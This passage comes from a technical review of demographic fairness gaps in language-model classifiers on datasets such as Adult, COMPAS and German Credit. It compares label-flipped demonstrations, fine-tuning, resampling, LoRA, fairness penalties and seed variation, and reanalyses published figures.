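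None of these tasks involved predicting outcomes for people from tables. Liu and colleagues suggest that labels mattered so much in their tests because GPT-3.5's pretraining data contained few tables, so the model relied more on the examples. That fits COMPAS, where accuracy fell below chance, but it explains Adult less well. Bordt and colleagues showed that GPT-3.5 had learned Adult unusually well, and ordinary text often links education with income. Both would help explain why 50 flipped examples failed to reverse the model's predictions on Adult.

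### Whether flipping reveals bias from pretraining

Liu and colleagues regard the success of flipping as further evidence that GPT-3.5's bias is inherent, but this does not follow from the smaller gap alone. Examples that favour women should narrow a gap in men's favour whether that gap came from a stereotype, accurate knowledge of incomes in 1994 or other labelled examples.

A traditional classifier has no pretraining, so it provides a baseline for the effect of flipping. If it treats the two labels symmetrically, training it on flipped labels reverses every prediction. The random forest's gaps on COMPAS would change from -0.271 and -0.199 to +0.271 and +0.199, and its accuracy would fall from about 67% to about 33%. Each gap would average zero across the true and flipped labels.

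GPT-3.5's two gaps average below zero on both datasets: -0.203 on Adult and -0.112 on COMPAS for statistical parity, and -0.117 and -0.069 for equal opportunity. Something besides the labels in the prompt therefore favoured men and defendants who were not African-American. The obvious source is pretraining, which taught the model what terms such as "Husband" or a high risk category usually imply, so Liu and colleagues are right to that extent.

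But the size of these averages is not evidence of prejudice beyond the differences in the data. Accurate knowledge of the difference in base rates, 19.5 percentage points on Adult and about 13 on COMPAS, would be enough to produce parity gaps this large. The equal opportunity averages are also no larger than the gaps of traditional classifiers. This calculation is rough because it assumes that flipped examples influence the model as strongly as true ones, and experiments with wrong labels show that they often do not.

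A better test would keep the labels true and choose different people as examples. A prompt in which 89% of the women and 70% of the men really are high earners has the same group rates as a flipped one, without teaching the model that education lowers income. If this prompt closed the gap as well as flipping does, the benefit of flipping would come from the mix of labels, and there would be no reason to accept the harm done by false labels.

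### Flipping only some of the labels

Li and colleagues tried a more targeted version, changing the label from unfavourable to favourable for some members of the disadvantaged group. A random set of 16 examples from Adult has about five women and eleven men, and three of the men are high earners. Relabelling one or two low-earning women as high earners would give both sexes roughly the same share of high incomes in the prompt. The men's examples would keep their true labels, so they would still show the real link between income and features such as education.

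The table compares this method with random, correctly labelled examples for GPT-4o-mini on natural test sets. The gaps are unsigned.

| Task | Parity gap, random | Parity gap, flipped | Equal opportunity gap, random | Equal opportunity gap, flipped | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.145 | 0.210 | 0.079 | 0.155 | 77.5% | 70.3% |
| Adult, race | 0.124 | 0.156 | 0.076 | 0.086 | 78.9% | 73.9% |
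| COMPAS, sex | 0.213 | 0.250 | 0.196 | 0.243 | 59.1% | 51.6% |
| COMPAS, race | 0.393 | 0.235 | 0.524 | 0.253 | 63.0% | 43.8% |
| Credit, sex | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.039 | 64.4% | 67.0% |
| Credit, age | 0.100 | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.046 | 67.4% | 67.6% |

In four of the six tasks, selective flipping left both gaps wider than true labels did. On Adult, the error rates are consistent with the parity gap of 0.210 by sex only if a larger share of men than women were predicted to have high incomes, so flipping did not overshoot and put women ahead. The share of all people predicted to have high incomes rose from about 30% to 40%, so the extra favourable labels probably raised the share for men as well as women.

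The largest improvement was on COMPAS by race, where accuracy was 43.8%. The model predicted no reoffending more often for defendants who did reoffend (about 42%) than for those who did not (about 32%), so the smaller gap has little value, as with GPT-3.5 on the same dataset.

Stronger models could lose even more accuracy. On Adult by race, flipping reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 82.7% with random examples to 53.6%, and DeepSeek-v3.2's from 81.3% to 56.9%. Both models predicted high incomes for about 60% of people. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only five points. In all three models, the equal opportunity gap narrowed (from 0.189 to 0.100 for GPT-5) but the parity gap widened.

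These results vary a good deal between experiments. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on natural samples of 512 people from Adult, flipping labels produced smaller gaps between the sexes than random examples did, but lower accuracy. The parity gap fell from 0.152 to 0.102, the equal opportunity gap from 0.042 to 0.028, and accuracy from 79.3% to 74.1%. Both experiments had only three runs, and with 16 examples the results depend heavily on which women are in the prompt and which of their labels change. In *Fair-CCD*, Liu, Sun and colleagues similarly describe the fairness gains of methods that rely on choosing demonstrations as highly unstable across models and tasks.

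On a balanced sample, the parity gap with flipped labels was 0.009. As with the average for all eight methods, differing base rates account for nearly all of the increase on the natural sample. In this experiment, the flipped examples nearly equalized the error rates of women and men but lowered accuracy by about five points.

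## Fine-tuning on the task data

The prompts in these experiments held at most 50 labelled examples, while Adult's training set has more than 30,000. Fine-tuning uses all of them, and the fine-tuned classifier then needs only the task description and the record of the person to classify.

### How training on labels moves the gap

Each training example consists of a serialized record and the correct answer, such as "greater than 50K". The model computes the probability of that answer, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise it. Over $N$ records, it minimizes

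$$L_{\text{labels}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a record, $y_i$ is its label and $\theta$ stands for the weights.

This loss is lowest when the model's probability of the favourable label for each kind of person equals the share of such people who have that label in the data. On Adult, the probabilities would then average 10.9% for women and 30.4% for men, whatever they were before training. Fine-tuning should therefore move the statistical parity gap towards the -0.195 in the labels, not towards zero. This narrows the gap for a model like GPT-3.5, which started at -0.399, but would widen it for a model that started near parity.

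The equal opportunity gap may also remain. Suppose a record's other features are four times as common among high earners as among low earners, for both sexes. The odds of a high income are 0.122 for women overall and 0.437 for men, so these features raise them to 0.49 and 1.75, or probabilities of 33% and 64%. At a threshold of 0.5, only the man gets the favourable prediction, even if both are high earners. A model that learns the labels well and uses sex will miss a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men.

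### GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API. On Adult, the fine-tuned model predicted high incomes for 7.9% of women and 26.9% of men, a statistical parity gap of -0.190, which is almost exactly the gap in the labels. Accuracy was 91.5% for women and 79.9% for men, slightly better than with 50 demonstrations. On COMPAS, the statistical parity gap was -0.193 and the equal opportunity gap was -0.148, both smaller than with demonstrations.

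Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that the gaps after in-context learning and fine-tuning are still larger than those of traditional classifiers, but in the body of the paper they call the fine-tuned model "comparable and sometimes significantly better". Their tables support the more favourable description. On COMPAS, the fine-tuned model had smaller gaps than both the random forest (-0.271 and -0.199) and the neural network. On Adult, the equal opportunity gap was 0.071 (unsigned) for GPT-3.5 and 0.123 for the neural network.

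The 0.071 figure is doubtful. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data in which they had oversampled women, and that version identified 47.6% of high-earning women. The version trained on the original data must have found about the same share, because its accuracy for women (91.5% against 91.3%) and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall (0.773 against 0.770), were nearly the same. It found 61.3% of high-earning men, so its equal opportunity gap was about -0.14. Estimating the gap from accuracy and F1 scores gives about -0.125 for the neural network, which agrees in size with the published 0.123, and about -0.20 for the random forest. On Adult, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was therefore probably about as fair as the neural network and somewhat fairer than the random forest. The abstract is still wrong about fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuned model was not clearly better than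 both.

Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 had narrower gaps on COMPAS than the traditional classifiers, but it was also less accurate, at about 61% compared with 66% to 67%. Replacing about 32% of the random forest's answers with coin flips would also lower its accuracy to 61%, and would shrink its expected gaps to about -0.185 and -0.136, slightly smaller than GPT-3.5's. The lost accuracy is therefore enough to explain GPT-3.5's narrower gaps.

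On German Credit, the gaps instead widened to 0.087 and 0.141 in women's favour, and accuracy stayed below 60%. The widening may be due to chance, because women's true positive rate had a standard deviation of 0.186 across the five runs, or three to four of the 19 good-risk women in the test set.

### Oversampling and undersampling

Resampling changes how often each group appears in the training data. Liu and colleagues tried oversampling, which repeats records from the smaller group, and undersampling, which drops records from the larger one. The table shows the results on COMPAS, with the statistical parity gap before the slash and the equal opportunity gap after it.

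| Model | Original data | Oversampled | Undersampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | -0.193 / -0.148 | -0.212 / -0.166 | -0.150 / -0.144 |
| Random forest | -0.271 / -0.199 | -0.250 / -0.184 | -0.270 / -0.211 |
| Neural network | -0.280 / -0.201 | -0.249 / -0.163 | -0.280 / -0.202 |

Oversampling slightly widened GPT-3.5's gaps, and undersampling narrowed mainly the parity gap. On the Adult dataset, oversampling women raised the share of high-earning men that GPT-3.5 identified from 61.3% to 70.2% but did not change the share of high-earning women it identified. The resulting equal opportunity gap was -0.226.

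Liu and colleagues contrast this with traditional classifiers, for which they say resampling usually works. The contrast is weak, because undersampling did not make either traditional model fairer on COMPAS, and oversampling made the neural network less fair on Adult. GPT-3.5's gaps on COMPAS also had standard deviations of roughly 0.03 to 0.05 across runs, about as large as the changes that Liu and colleagues attribute to resampling.

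This kind of resampling is also unlikely to do much, because it doesn't change the gap in the labels. Repeating women's records at random gives women more weight in the loss, but 10.9% of them still have high incomes. Closing the gap would require resampling by group and label together. For example, repeating each high-earning woman's record about 3.6 times would raise women's base rate in the training data to men's 30.4%. The training data would then no longer match the real population, so the model would lose some accuracy on real records.

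### Two newer models

Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on all six of their tasks. The table compares fine-tuning without bias mitigation to the average for traditional classifiers, also without mitigation. It shows the size of each gap but not its direction.

| Task | Parity, GPT-4o-mini | Parity, Qwen | Parity, traditional | Equal opp., GPT-4o-mini | Equal opp., Qwen | Equal opp., traditional |
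|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.168 | 0.203 | 0.181 | 0.055 | 0.119 | 0.096 |
| Adult, race | 0.093 | 0.122 | 0.098 | 0.059 | 0.126 | 0.077 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.224 | 0.134 | 0.284 | 0.199 | 0.060 | 0.221 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.432 | 0.229 | 0.287 | 0.618 | 0.117 | 0.236 |
| Credit, sex | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| Credit, age | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.053 | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.030 |

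On Adult, both language models had parity gaps by sex close to the gap in the labels, as expected if training worked. Both were 87.1% accurate, compared with 84.9% for the traditional classifiers. GPT-4o-mini's gaps were similar to or smaller than the traditional classifiers' gaps, except for the gap by race on COMPAS.

Li and colleagues report that fine-tuning made gaps 42% to 54% smaller than in-context learning did, depending on the measure. That comparison covers only versions in which they had first debiased the training data. With plain fine-tuning, without debiasing, GPT-4o-mini's average gaps over the six tasks were slightly larger than with demonstrations (0.165 against 0.148 for parity, and 0.160 against 0.152 for equal opportunity). Excluding the COMPAS by race task, the parity gap was still slightly larger than with demonstrations (0.111 against 0.099), but the equal opportunity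 gap was smaller (0.069 against 0.085). Plain fine-tuning clearly improved accuracy, which rose from 78.5% to 87.1% on Adult by sex and from 66.9% to 82.1% on credit by sex.

#### Debiasing the data first

The debiased versions used three methods designed for traditional classifiers: correlation tuning, LTDD, and FairMask. Correlation tuning had narrowed those classifiers' gaps by race on COMPAS. LTDD uses linear regression to find the parts of other features that the protected attribute predicts, and removes them. FairMask replaces the recorded protected attribute with a value estimated from the other features.

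Compared with plain fine-tuning, these methods reduced the gaps by another 39% to 45% on average. Accuracy fell by about 2%, but F1 scores fell by 5% to 6%, which suggests that some models became worse at finding the rarer class. The clearest case is GPT-4o-mini with LTDD on Adult. Its parity gap by sex was 0.017, but its accuracy and recall imply that it identified only about 15% of high earners. FairMask gave a much better result on the same task, with gaps of 0.133 and 0.016 at 86.7% accuracy.

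The fine-tuned models had smaller average gaps than traditional classifiers with mitigation in 11 of 18 comparisons, but none of these advantages was statistically significant. The lack of significance does not prove that the two approaches are equally fair, because each side of the comparison pools methods that differ widely. On Adult, for example, GPT-4o-mini with FairMask had a smaller equal opportunity gap and higher accuracy than the average traditional method. Fine-tuning cost an average of $8.32 and took an average of 1.1 hours per task and method, a small expense for a bank but far more than a logistic regression needs.

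#### COMPAS by race

Plain fine-tuning failed badly in one case, lowering GPT-4o-mini's equal opportunity gap by race on COMPAS only from 0.778 zero-shot to 0.618. The traditional classifiers learned from the same labels and had an average gap of 0.236, so a model trained on these labels need not treat the groups this differently.

GPT-4o-mini could predict reoffending about as well without most of the racial gap, but ordinary training did not produce this result. Training on data debiased with correlation tuning reduced the model's equal opportunity gap from 0.618 to 0.051 and its parity gap from 0.432 to 0.117, while its F1 score barely changed (0.670 to 0.664). FairMask reduced the equal opportunity gap to 0.156, with an F1 score of 0.667.

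Qwen had an equal opportunity gap of only 0.117 after plain fine-tuning, but it had less room for a gap than GPT-4o-mini because it made more favourable predictions. Judging by the two models' scores, Qwen predicted no reoffending for about 81% of defendants and caught about 31% of those who reoffended, whereas GPT-4o-mini predicted no reoffending for about 57% and caught about 62%. With LTDD, Qwen predicted no reoffending for only about half of the defendants, which left more room for a gap, yet its parity gap fell from 0.229 to 0.092. Its accuracy also fell, from 64.5% to 62.0%.

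Li and colleagues do not report Qwen's zero-shot gap, so it is unclear whether training removed a large gap or Qwen never had one. Either way, after the same kind of training on the same data, one model can have a gap five times as wide as another's.

### Low-rank updates

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model, which takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted matrix is

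$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $A$ and $B$ contain about 65,500 between them, or 0.4% as many.

A correction this small might capture the patterns of the largest groups and miss those of smaller ones. Researchers had already found this problem with pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights, and with training methods that add noise to protect privacy. In *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether LoRA has the same problem. (This is not the team that built the ACS tasks.) They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B to detect hate speech, with and without LoRA, and compared results for messages about different religions, races, genders and sexualities.

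LoRA was not consistently less fair than full fine-tuning. It was worse for some groups and better for others, and switching between the two base models could reverse the direction. In tests on face images, LoRA appeared less fair with a weak base model but as fair as full fine-tuning with a stronger one. Changing the rank had little effect. In *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025) got similar overall results for hate speech with Llama 2 7B, although they also cite work in which LoRA preserved unwanted biases from the base model.

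Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues mainly studied another way to change the weights. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group's data and subtracted the original weights from each copy, which gave one set of weight changes per group, called a task vector. They then multiplied all the vectors by a common factor $\lambda$ and added them to the original model. In the gender experiments, values of $\lambda$ above about 0.3 kept accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning and usually narrowed the gaps in selection rates and error rates.

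Adding one group's vector to a model that was already fine-tuned had less predictable effects. The vector for men narrowed the average gaps between gender groups. The vector for women improved accuracy on messages about trans women but tended to worsen the fairness measures for men. The vector for Native Americans widened the racial gaps without changing accuracy. Some groups were very small, the smallest with 59 messages, so part of this variation may be noise.

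The mathematical argument for the method is also limited because it assumes that the groups differ only in the protected attribute, so that a model with equal weight on every group has no parity gap. This assumption fails on Adult and COMPAS, where base rates differ. These low-rank experiments give no reason to avoid LoRA on fairness grounds, but they do not show how it would behave in credit or income prediction, since none of them used tables of personal records.

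### Adding a fairness penalty to the loss

Training on labels alone can widen the gap in false positive rates between groups. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), a Google study of toxicity detection, compared a prompted PaLM 2 model, without further training, with a logistic regression trained on that model's internal activations. A false positive in this task harms people because it flags an acceptable comment as toxic. The prompted model wrongly flagged comments about Muslims 1.89 times as often as comments about Christians. For the trained classifier, the ratio was 2.24. The ratio for comments about Jewish people rose from 1.48 to 1.71.

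Fine-tuning on other data from the same field may carry a similar risk. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) tested several language models on loan decisions without training them on the test datasets. FinMA-7B, the only model fine-tuned for finance, showed large gaps by both measures on German data, where Llama 3 8B showed none. It also had the largest equal opportunity gap on Ghanaian data. Because the comparison included only one finance model, these gaps could come from its base model or training recipe rather than from bias in financial records.

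The most direct remedy is to make the gap part of what training minimizes:

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda D.$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between groups and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that difference in the loss. Cherepanova and colleagues used a loss of this form to tune soft prompts. In the Google study, $D$ was the difference between groups in the distribution of scores that the classifier gave to non-toxic comments about them. Shrinking that difference brings the groups' false positive rates closer together without forcing equal selection rates. The penalty produced a better trade-off between fairness and performance than correcting the scores after training, and both worked better than asking the model to be fair.

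*Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) adds a penalty for the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. It calculates the gap from the probability the model gives to the correct answer rather than from right-or-wrong decisions, because a penalty has to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights and a decision changes only when the score crosses the threshold. In the paper's data, 90.3% of patients were non-Hispanic and 4.3% were Hispanic, so ordinary LoRA training mostly improved results for the majority, whose cases dominate the loss.

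Fairness penalties usually require each training record to include the protected attribute, which developers may not be allowed to see. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between a developer who has the task labels and an auditor who has the protected attributes. The auditor trains a LoRA correction that predicts the attribute and shares only that correction. The developer then trains a separate correction for the task, with a penalty for overlap with the auditor's. On face images, this consistently reduced bias and kept or improved accuracy. Subtracting the auditor's correction from the model before training had no clear benefit.

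The choice of $D$ determines which gap shrinks. *FairLoRA* (Sukumaran, Romero-Sorian and Feizi, 2024), which penalized uneven losses in image classifiers, recommends checking several fairness measures, not only the one in the training loss. Fairness penalties have been tested much less than debiased training data for language models that classify tabular records.

### Variation between training runs

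The results of fine-tuning depend partly on a random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and, in many set-ups, the starting values of new weights. Two runs that differ only in the seed can end with the same accuracy but different fairness gaps. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) fine-tuned the language model DeBERTa-large to detect hateful text and found that the equalized odds gap between religious groups ranged from 0.11 to 0.30 across seeds, while balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the two classes) stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reviews similar evidence, including tests on 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their pretraining seed.

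GPT-3.5's parity gap on Adult also varied more after fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of 0.035 across five fine-tuned runs, compared with 0.003 across five zero-shot runs. The fine-tuned gap averaged -0.190, but a single fine-tuned model could easily have had a gap of -0.155 or -0.225.

Repeating the fine-tuning with a different random seed can also change individual decisions. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, fine-tuned the language model T0 40 times on the same task, changing only the seed. With 512 training records from Adult, the models averaged 85% accuracy, yet 11% of people received different predictions from different models. On German Credit, the figure was 23%. On a dataset of hospital readmissions, 20% of predictions were confident but unstable, as measured by how the model's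 score changes when its input changes slightly. Hamman and colleagues did not compare groups, so their results do not show whether women or men receive more of these arbitrary decisions.

The most detailed measurements come from speech recognition. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech model containing a language model, using six random seeds. Across seeds, the error rate varied by 0.04 percentage points on speech like the training data and by 4.68 points for Black speakers. In a grid of three seeds and three levels of audio compression, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, but compression mattered more for the age and gender gaps. Doubling and diversifying the training data reduced the effect of the seed, but training for three passes instead of one did not.

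A confidence interval based on the test set does not include this uncertainty, because it treats the trained model as fixed. Li and colleagues have the same problem in their fine-tuning results. They kept one training split and repeated only the evaluation, so the averages do not show how much the gaps would change with a new training run. GPT-4o-mini's 0.618 on COMPAS is too large to attribute to ordinary seed noise, but the smaller differences between GPT-4o-mini, Qwen and the traditional classifiers on Adult could change with retraining.

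## The gaps that remain after mitigation

Few studies tested instructions, demonstrations and fine-tuning side by side, so they are hard to rank by residual gap, the gap left after mitigation. The table lists some of the best results for Adult by sex and COMPAS by race. The gaps are absolute values, with statistical parity before the slash and equal opportunity after it. Only rows with the same letter are comparable.

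| Row | Method | Adult, gaps | Adult, accuracy | COMPAS, gaps | COMPAS, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Traditional classifiers with mitigation | 0.102 / 0.060 | 84.4% | 0.080 / 0.058 | 64.3% |
| A | GPT-4o-mini, searched demonstrations | 0.088 / 0.028 | 81.7% | 0.111 / 0.185 | 60.4% |
| A | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on debiased data | 0.133 / 0.016 | 86.7% | 0.117 / 0.051 | about 67% |
| B | GPT-3.5, 50 random demonstrations | 0.257 / 0.271 | about 82% | 0.252 / 0.214 | about 64% |
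| B | GPT-3.5, plain fine-tuning | 0.190 / about 0.14 | about 84% | 0.193 / 0.148 | about 61% |
| C | Mixtral 8x7B, rewritten instruction | at most 0.05 / not reported | 78% | not tested | not tested |

The A rows come from Li and colleagues, the B rows from Liu and colleagues, and the C row from Cherepanova and colleagues. The three teams used different language models and test sets. Cherepanova and colleagues also used a different measure, the ratio of selection rates. Their ratio of 0.95 means that the two rates differ by at most 0.05. They chose the instruction partly by its ratio on the test set.

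Each A row also shows one of several methods, and the method differs between the two datasets. A user who had to choose a method in advance would probably get worse results than these rows show.

On COMPAS, fine-tuning on debiased data clearly beat demonstrations, which left a much wider equal opportunity gap. It is less clear which method did better on Adult, where demonstrations left a smaller parity gap but fine-tuning was more accurate.

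### Base rates and unequal errors

Different base rates produce a parity gap even when error rates are equal, and unequal error rates can widen or narrow it. The base-rate formula extends to cover both effects:

$$\Delta_{SP} = (\overline{TPR}-\overline{FPR})(p_d-p_a) + \bar{p}\,\Delta_{TPR} + (1-\bar{p})\,\Delta_{FPR}.$$

A bar marks the average of the two groups' values, and $\Delta$ is the disadvantaged group's value minus the advantaged group's. The first term is the gap that the labels imply for a classifier of this quality. The other two terms come from unequal true positive rates and unequal false positive rates.

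Liu and colleagues' results by group imply that the base rates in their test sets are about 13% for women and 30% for men on Adult, and 49% for African-American defendants and 61% for others on COMPAS. Given these rates, the parity gaps divide as follows.

| Model | Parity gap | From base rates | From true positive rates | From false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, GPT-3.5 zero-shot | -0.40 | -0.07 | -0.10 | -0.22 |
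| Adult, GPT-3.5 with 50 demonstrations | -0.26 | -0.08 | -0.06 | -0.12 |
| Adult, GPT-3.5 fine-tuned | -0.19 | -0.08 | -0.03 | -0.08 |
| COMPAS, GPT-3.5 zero-shot | -0.42 | -0.03 | -0.18 | -0.21 |
| COMPAS, GPT-3.5 with 50 demonstrations | -0.25 | -0.03 | -0.12 | -0.10 |
| COMPAS, GPT-3.5 fine-tuned | -0.19 | -0.02 | -0.08 | -0.09 |
| COMPAS, random forest | -0.27 | -0.03 | -0.11 | -0.13 |

Demonstrations and fine-tuning barely changed the part due to base rates. All of the improvement came from more equal errors.

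The fine-tuned model's parity gap on Adult, -0.190, is close to the gap in the labels (-0.195 in the full dataset and about -0.17 in this test set), but the difference in labels explains less than half of it. An equally accurate model with the same error rates for men and women would have a gap of only about -0.08, because an imperfect classifier reproduces only part of the difference in labels. The rest arises because the model gave the favourable prediction to about 12% of low-earning men but only 2% of low-earning women, and correctly identified a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women.

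On COMPAS, differences in base rates explain only about an eighth of the gap for both the random forest and the fine-tuned language model. But a model that learns accurately from labels whose base rates differ between groups can also make unequal errors, so unequal errors don't prove prejudice.

The same calculation helps rank the two GPT-4o-mini results on Adult. Li and colleagues' figures imply that the true positive rate exceeded the false positive rate by about 0.33 with searched demonstrations and 0.55 after fine-tuning on debiased data. Multiplying these by the 0.195 difference in base rates gives label-implied gaps of 0.064 and 0.108. The rest of each parity gap, about 0.025, comes from unequal errors. The demonstrations left a smaller parity gap because the model was worse at telling high earners from low earners, not because it treated women more fairly.

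### Closing one gap can open another

To reach parity on Adult, the error part has to cancel the base-rate part. For the GPT-4o-mini model fine-tuned on debiased data, errors would have to favour women by about 0.108. Narrowing a large gap can make errors more equal until the gap reaches roughly -0.1, after which narrowing it to zero makes them less equal.

Cherepanova and colleagues measured both parity and equalized odds as ratios, where 1 is ideal. Their results include ratios above and below 1.

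| Model and dataset | Method | Parity ratio | Equalized odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Adult | Rewritten instruction | 0.78 → 0.94 | 0.90 → 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B, ACS Income | Chosen neighbours | 0.86 → 0.99 | 0.89 → 0.59 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, ACS Income | Chosen neighbours | 0.85 → 0.93 | 0.96 → 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B, Adult | Chosen neighbours | 0.36 → 0.93 | 0.43 → 0.68 |
| Mistral 7B, ACS Public Coverage | Rewritten instruction | 0.49 → 0.94 | 0.26 → 0.88 |

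The first three models already had fairly equal error rates, and moving them towards parity made those rates less equal. Mistral started much further from parity on Adult and Public Coverage, and both ratios improved. The drop from 0.89 to 0.59 may look worse than it is, because a ratio of two low false positive rates can shift a lot when the rates change very little.

Traditional methods can overshoot in the same way. Li and colleagues tested adversarial debiasing, which trains a classifier against a second model that predicts the protected attribute from the classifier's predictions. On the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, this cut the average parity gap from 0.181 to 0.048 but widened the equal opportunity gap from 0.096 to 0.218. These figures are possible only if high-earning women had become more likely than high-earning men to get the favourable prediction. Accuracy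 fell by less than one percentage point, so a user who checked only parity and accuracy would think the method had worked well.

A smaller gap also does not show which groups gained or lost. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested seven mitigation methods on 12 tasks with several protected attributes. The methods tended to lower selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates for the most privileged group and raise them for the least privileged. The paper contrasts this with earlier findings on image and text tasks, where mitigation usually made the most privileged group worse off without helping the least privileged. The COMPAS results for GPT-3.5 with 50 demonstrations resemble those earlier findings, since true positive rates fell for both groups.

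### Effects on other attributes

A method that narrows the gap between women and men may widen the gap between races, and this is common with traditional classifiers. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) cites earlier work in which methods aimed at one attribute reduced fairness on another in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in up to 88.3%.

Reducing bias on one attribute can worsen it on another, and the size of this side effect depends heavily on the method. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025), which proposes correlation tuning, reports that correlation tuning, LTDD and FairMask worsened bias on the other attribute by no more than 5%. Fair-SMOTE and FairGenerate, which generate artificial training records, had much larger side effects. This is encouraging for fine-tuning, because Li and colleagues used the first three methods to debias their training data.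 But they evaluated each model only on the attribute they had targeted, so it is unknown whether the side effects stay small in a language model.

Paraschou and colleagues looked for such effects in three small language models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about pairs of people. In half of the questions, the text does not give enough information to choose between the two people, so the correct answer is "unknown". The researchers trained the models on 3,847 questions about gender to prefer correct answers over wrong ones, then tested them on nine attributes.

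Overall accuracy improved for most attributes, but on questions that didn't give enough information to answer, all three models became significantly worse when the people differed in physical appearance. Accuracy also fell on some of these questions about sexual orientation and disability. The training may have made the models more likely to guess, because half of the training questions gave enough information and training on them rewarded naming a person. These results measure accuracy rather than gaps in selection rates, so they are only indirect evidence about lending or sentencing.

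*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found similar side effects with four methods that do not retrain the model on task data. In tests of ten models for stereotypes about gender, profession, religion and race, reducing one kind of bias often increased another. Most runs also made the models worse at general language tasks.

General training can also affect groups unevenly. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten pairs of models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions and human preferences. This training raised the hiring rate of women relative to otherwise identical men by about 11%, and of Black candidates relative to white ones by about 8%. It lowered the hiring rate of disabled candidates relative to non-disabled ones by about 5%.

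Wang and colleagues report these changes as increases of 396%, 413% and 152% over the original effects. The percentages are large partly because, before this training, the models barely responded to anything, including candidates' qualifications. The weight they gave to qualifications rose by between 235% and 352%. The disability penalty therefore grew in absolute terms but shrank relative to the influence of qualifications.

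### Groups defined by two attributes

Equal rates by sex and by race do not guarantee equal rates for every combination of the two. Suppose four groups of equal size apply for a loan, and a bank approves 10% of Black women, 30% of Black men, 30% of white women and 10% of white men. The approval rate is 20% for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants, so both parity gaps are zero. Yet white women are three times as likely as Black women to get a loan.

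*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared how often language models gave good scores to different groups of candidates by dividing the lowest group's rate by the highest group's. The ratio across racial groups was 0.774 for GPT-4o, 0.773 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.809 for DeepSeek R1. It fell to 0.620 for both Gemini and DeepSeek when candidates were grouped by race and sex together. DeepSeek would therefore pass the four-fifths rule, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8, for race alone but not for race and sex combined.

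Some fall is unavoidable, because the rate for a race is an average of the rates for its women and men and so lies between them. The paper attributes the low ratios to bias in the models, but differences in qualifications between the groups could also lower them. The paper also compares the language models with its authors' own product, Match Score, whose lowest ratio for combined groups was 0.906.

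By contrast, Wang and colleagues found no significant interactions between sex, race and disability. In their profiles, the effect of being a Black woman was about what one would predict from the separate effects of race and sex. Combined groups do not always face an extra disadvantage, but they still need to be checked separately. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on BBQ questions that combine race with gender or with social class. None was consistently both fair and reliable, and outcomes could remain uneven even where the measured disparity was low.

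Adding examples to the prompt can widen disparities between groups, whether the groups are defined by one attribute or several. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) used Llama Guard 3 8B, a model that flags harmful text, to detect biased statements. With five examples in the prompt, the disparity in the share of biased statements missed rose from 0.510 to 0.724 across target groups. For statements that target gender and race together, the disparity rose from 0.537 to 0.717. Disparities in false alarms hardly changed, so a check limited to false alarms would have missed these increases.

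### Correcting a closed model's outputs

Post-processing adjusts a model's predictions without changing the model, so it works on commercial systems whose weights are secret. The simplest version needs only the labels the model outputs and each person's group. It switches some of those labels at random until both groups have the same true and false positive rates.

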